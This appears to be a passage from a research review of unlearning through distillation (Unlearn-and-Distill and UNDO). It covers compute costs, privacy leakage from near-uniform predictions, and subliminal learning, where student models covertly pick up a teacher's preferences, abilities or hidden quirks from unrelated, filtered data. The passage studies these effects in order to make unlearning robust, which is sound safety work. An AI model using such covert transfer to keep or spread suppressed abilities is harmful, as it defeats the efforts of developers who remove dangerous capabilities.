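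Fabien called the results underwhelming. By his reading, getting halfway to the robustness of training on filtered data takes about 30% of the compute of training from scratch, when one might have hoped to get nearly all the way with 1%. He had also expected complete distillation to take about a tenth of the compute of pretraining, but here it took about as much. One of the paper's authors was also surprised and offered two possible reasons. They had not adjusted the temperature, a setting that flattens the teacher's probabilities and might speed up learning, and they had undertrained the original models, which made retraining appear to need unusually little compute.

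The original language model was clearly undertrained. Its English loss of 4.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 140, so it was a poor model of English even before unlearning. If a well-trained model took much longer to pretrain but not much longer to distil, UNDO would look better at scale. Gemma's failure to recover at higher values of α suggests the opposite.

The strongest practical case for Unlearn-and-Distill is that companies often already distil large models into small ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning first adds very little to the cost. In the main experiments, however, student and teacher were the same size. The argument helps UNDO less directly, because the damaged student is a copy of the teacher and therefore just as large. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from a damaged version of an existing smaller model instead, but they have not tested this.

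Adding noise only where the unwanted ability resides might also take less compute. Fabien and Lee's team both consider this promising. Lee's team expects it to work better for single facts, which researchers can sometimes trace to particular parts of a network, than for broad abilities like deception, which depend on many skills at once.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), a personal account by the paper's first author, is more pessimistic than the paper. It argues that robust unlearning after training may be impossible with little compute, because a network does not store each ability separately and removing one means rebuilding structure that supports many others. On this view, the developer has to damage the model, then repair it and check that the ability does not return. The author prefers methods that prepare for removal during training, such as gradient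 routing, which confines unwanted material to a designated part of the network.

That seems right as a warning about broad abilities learned in pretraining, but the evidence that removal with little compute is impossible in general is limited. It comes mainly from two artificial tasks on models of at most 300 million parameters. Deeb and Roger's tests also include at least one apparent exception, since gradient ascent may have come close to removing birthdays the model had learned through fine-tuning. It may be possible to remove a few recently learned facts with little compute, but not a language.

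Near-uniform predictions are a good way to remove an ability, but they cause a problem for privacy requests. On one person's records, they would be less confident than those of an oracle, a model never trained on the records, and this difference would reveal the deletion. A student trained to copy those predictions would presumably have the same weakness, even if its weights had never held the records.

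### Subliminal learning

*Bitter Lessons* also connects the results to subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student on number sequences generated by a teacher that favoured owls, and the student came to favour owls too. This happened only when the two models shared a base model.

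The theory behind this concerns the weights. As *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) summarises it, one small enough step of training on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. If the teacher's weights still hold a suppressed ability, the student could move towards that too. A student with unrelated random weights should not, which would explain why Unlearn-and-Distill works. (It can't explain the oracle-matching result, where the teacher had no Korean to pass on and the knowledge was already in the student.)

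The theory is less reassuring for UNDO, because an UNDO student starts as a shrunken copy of its teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes the condition for subliminal learning as starting sufficiently close to the teacher. A low α might therefore leave the student close enough for distillation to bring the suppressed ability back. This would explain why resistance grows with α, but so would the simpler possibility that less damage leaves more of the ability in place. The published experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

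Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made the risk look more serious in some ways by showing, in *Beyond Owls*, that abilities can pass to a student as well as preferences. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student from the same base model on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts, after filtering out digits and words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. In another test, training on unrelated answers raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

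The transfer also depended on the training signal. On the random-network task, the student learned nothing useful about the outputs when trained on the teacher's sampled text, and the transfer appeared only when it copied the teacher's probabilities. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) likewise found that copying probabilities transferred hidden quirks faster than training on text, because probabilities include information about words the teacher never wrote. Unlearn-and-Distill and UNDO both copy probabilities.

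Random starting weights may not fully block subliminal learning either. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports it between models that did not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. This weakens the explanation in *Bitter Lessons*, but not the measured result that fresh students relearned slowly. However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the effect only with low-rank training such as LoRA, and not when training updated all the weights, which is much closer to how UNDO distills.

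None of these papers used an unlearned teacher, and nobody outside the original group appears to have repeated the UNDO experiments. A fairly simple direct test would be to distil one unlearned teacher into two students, one starting from new random weights and the other from the same random weights the original model had before pretraining. If sharing starting weights helps pass suppressed abilities from teacher to student, the second student should relearn them faster than the first.
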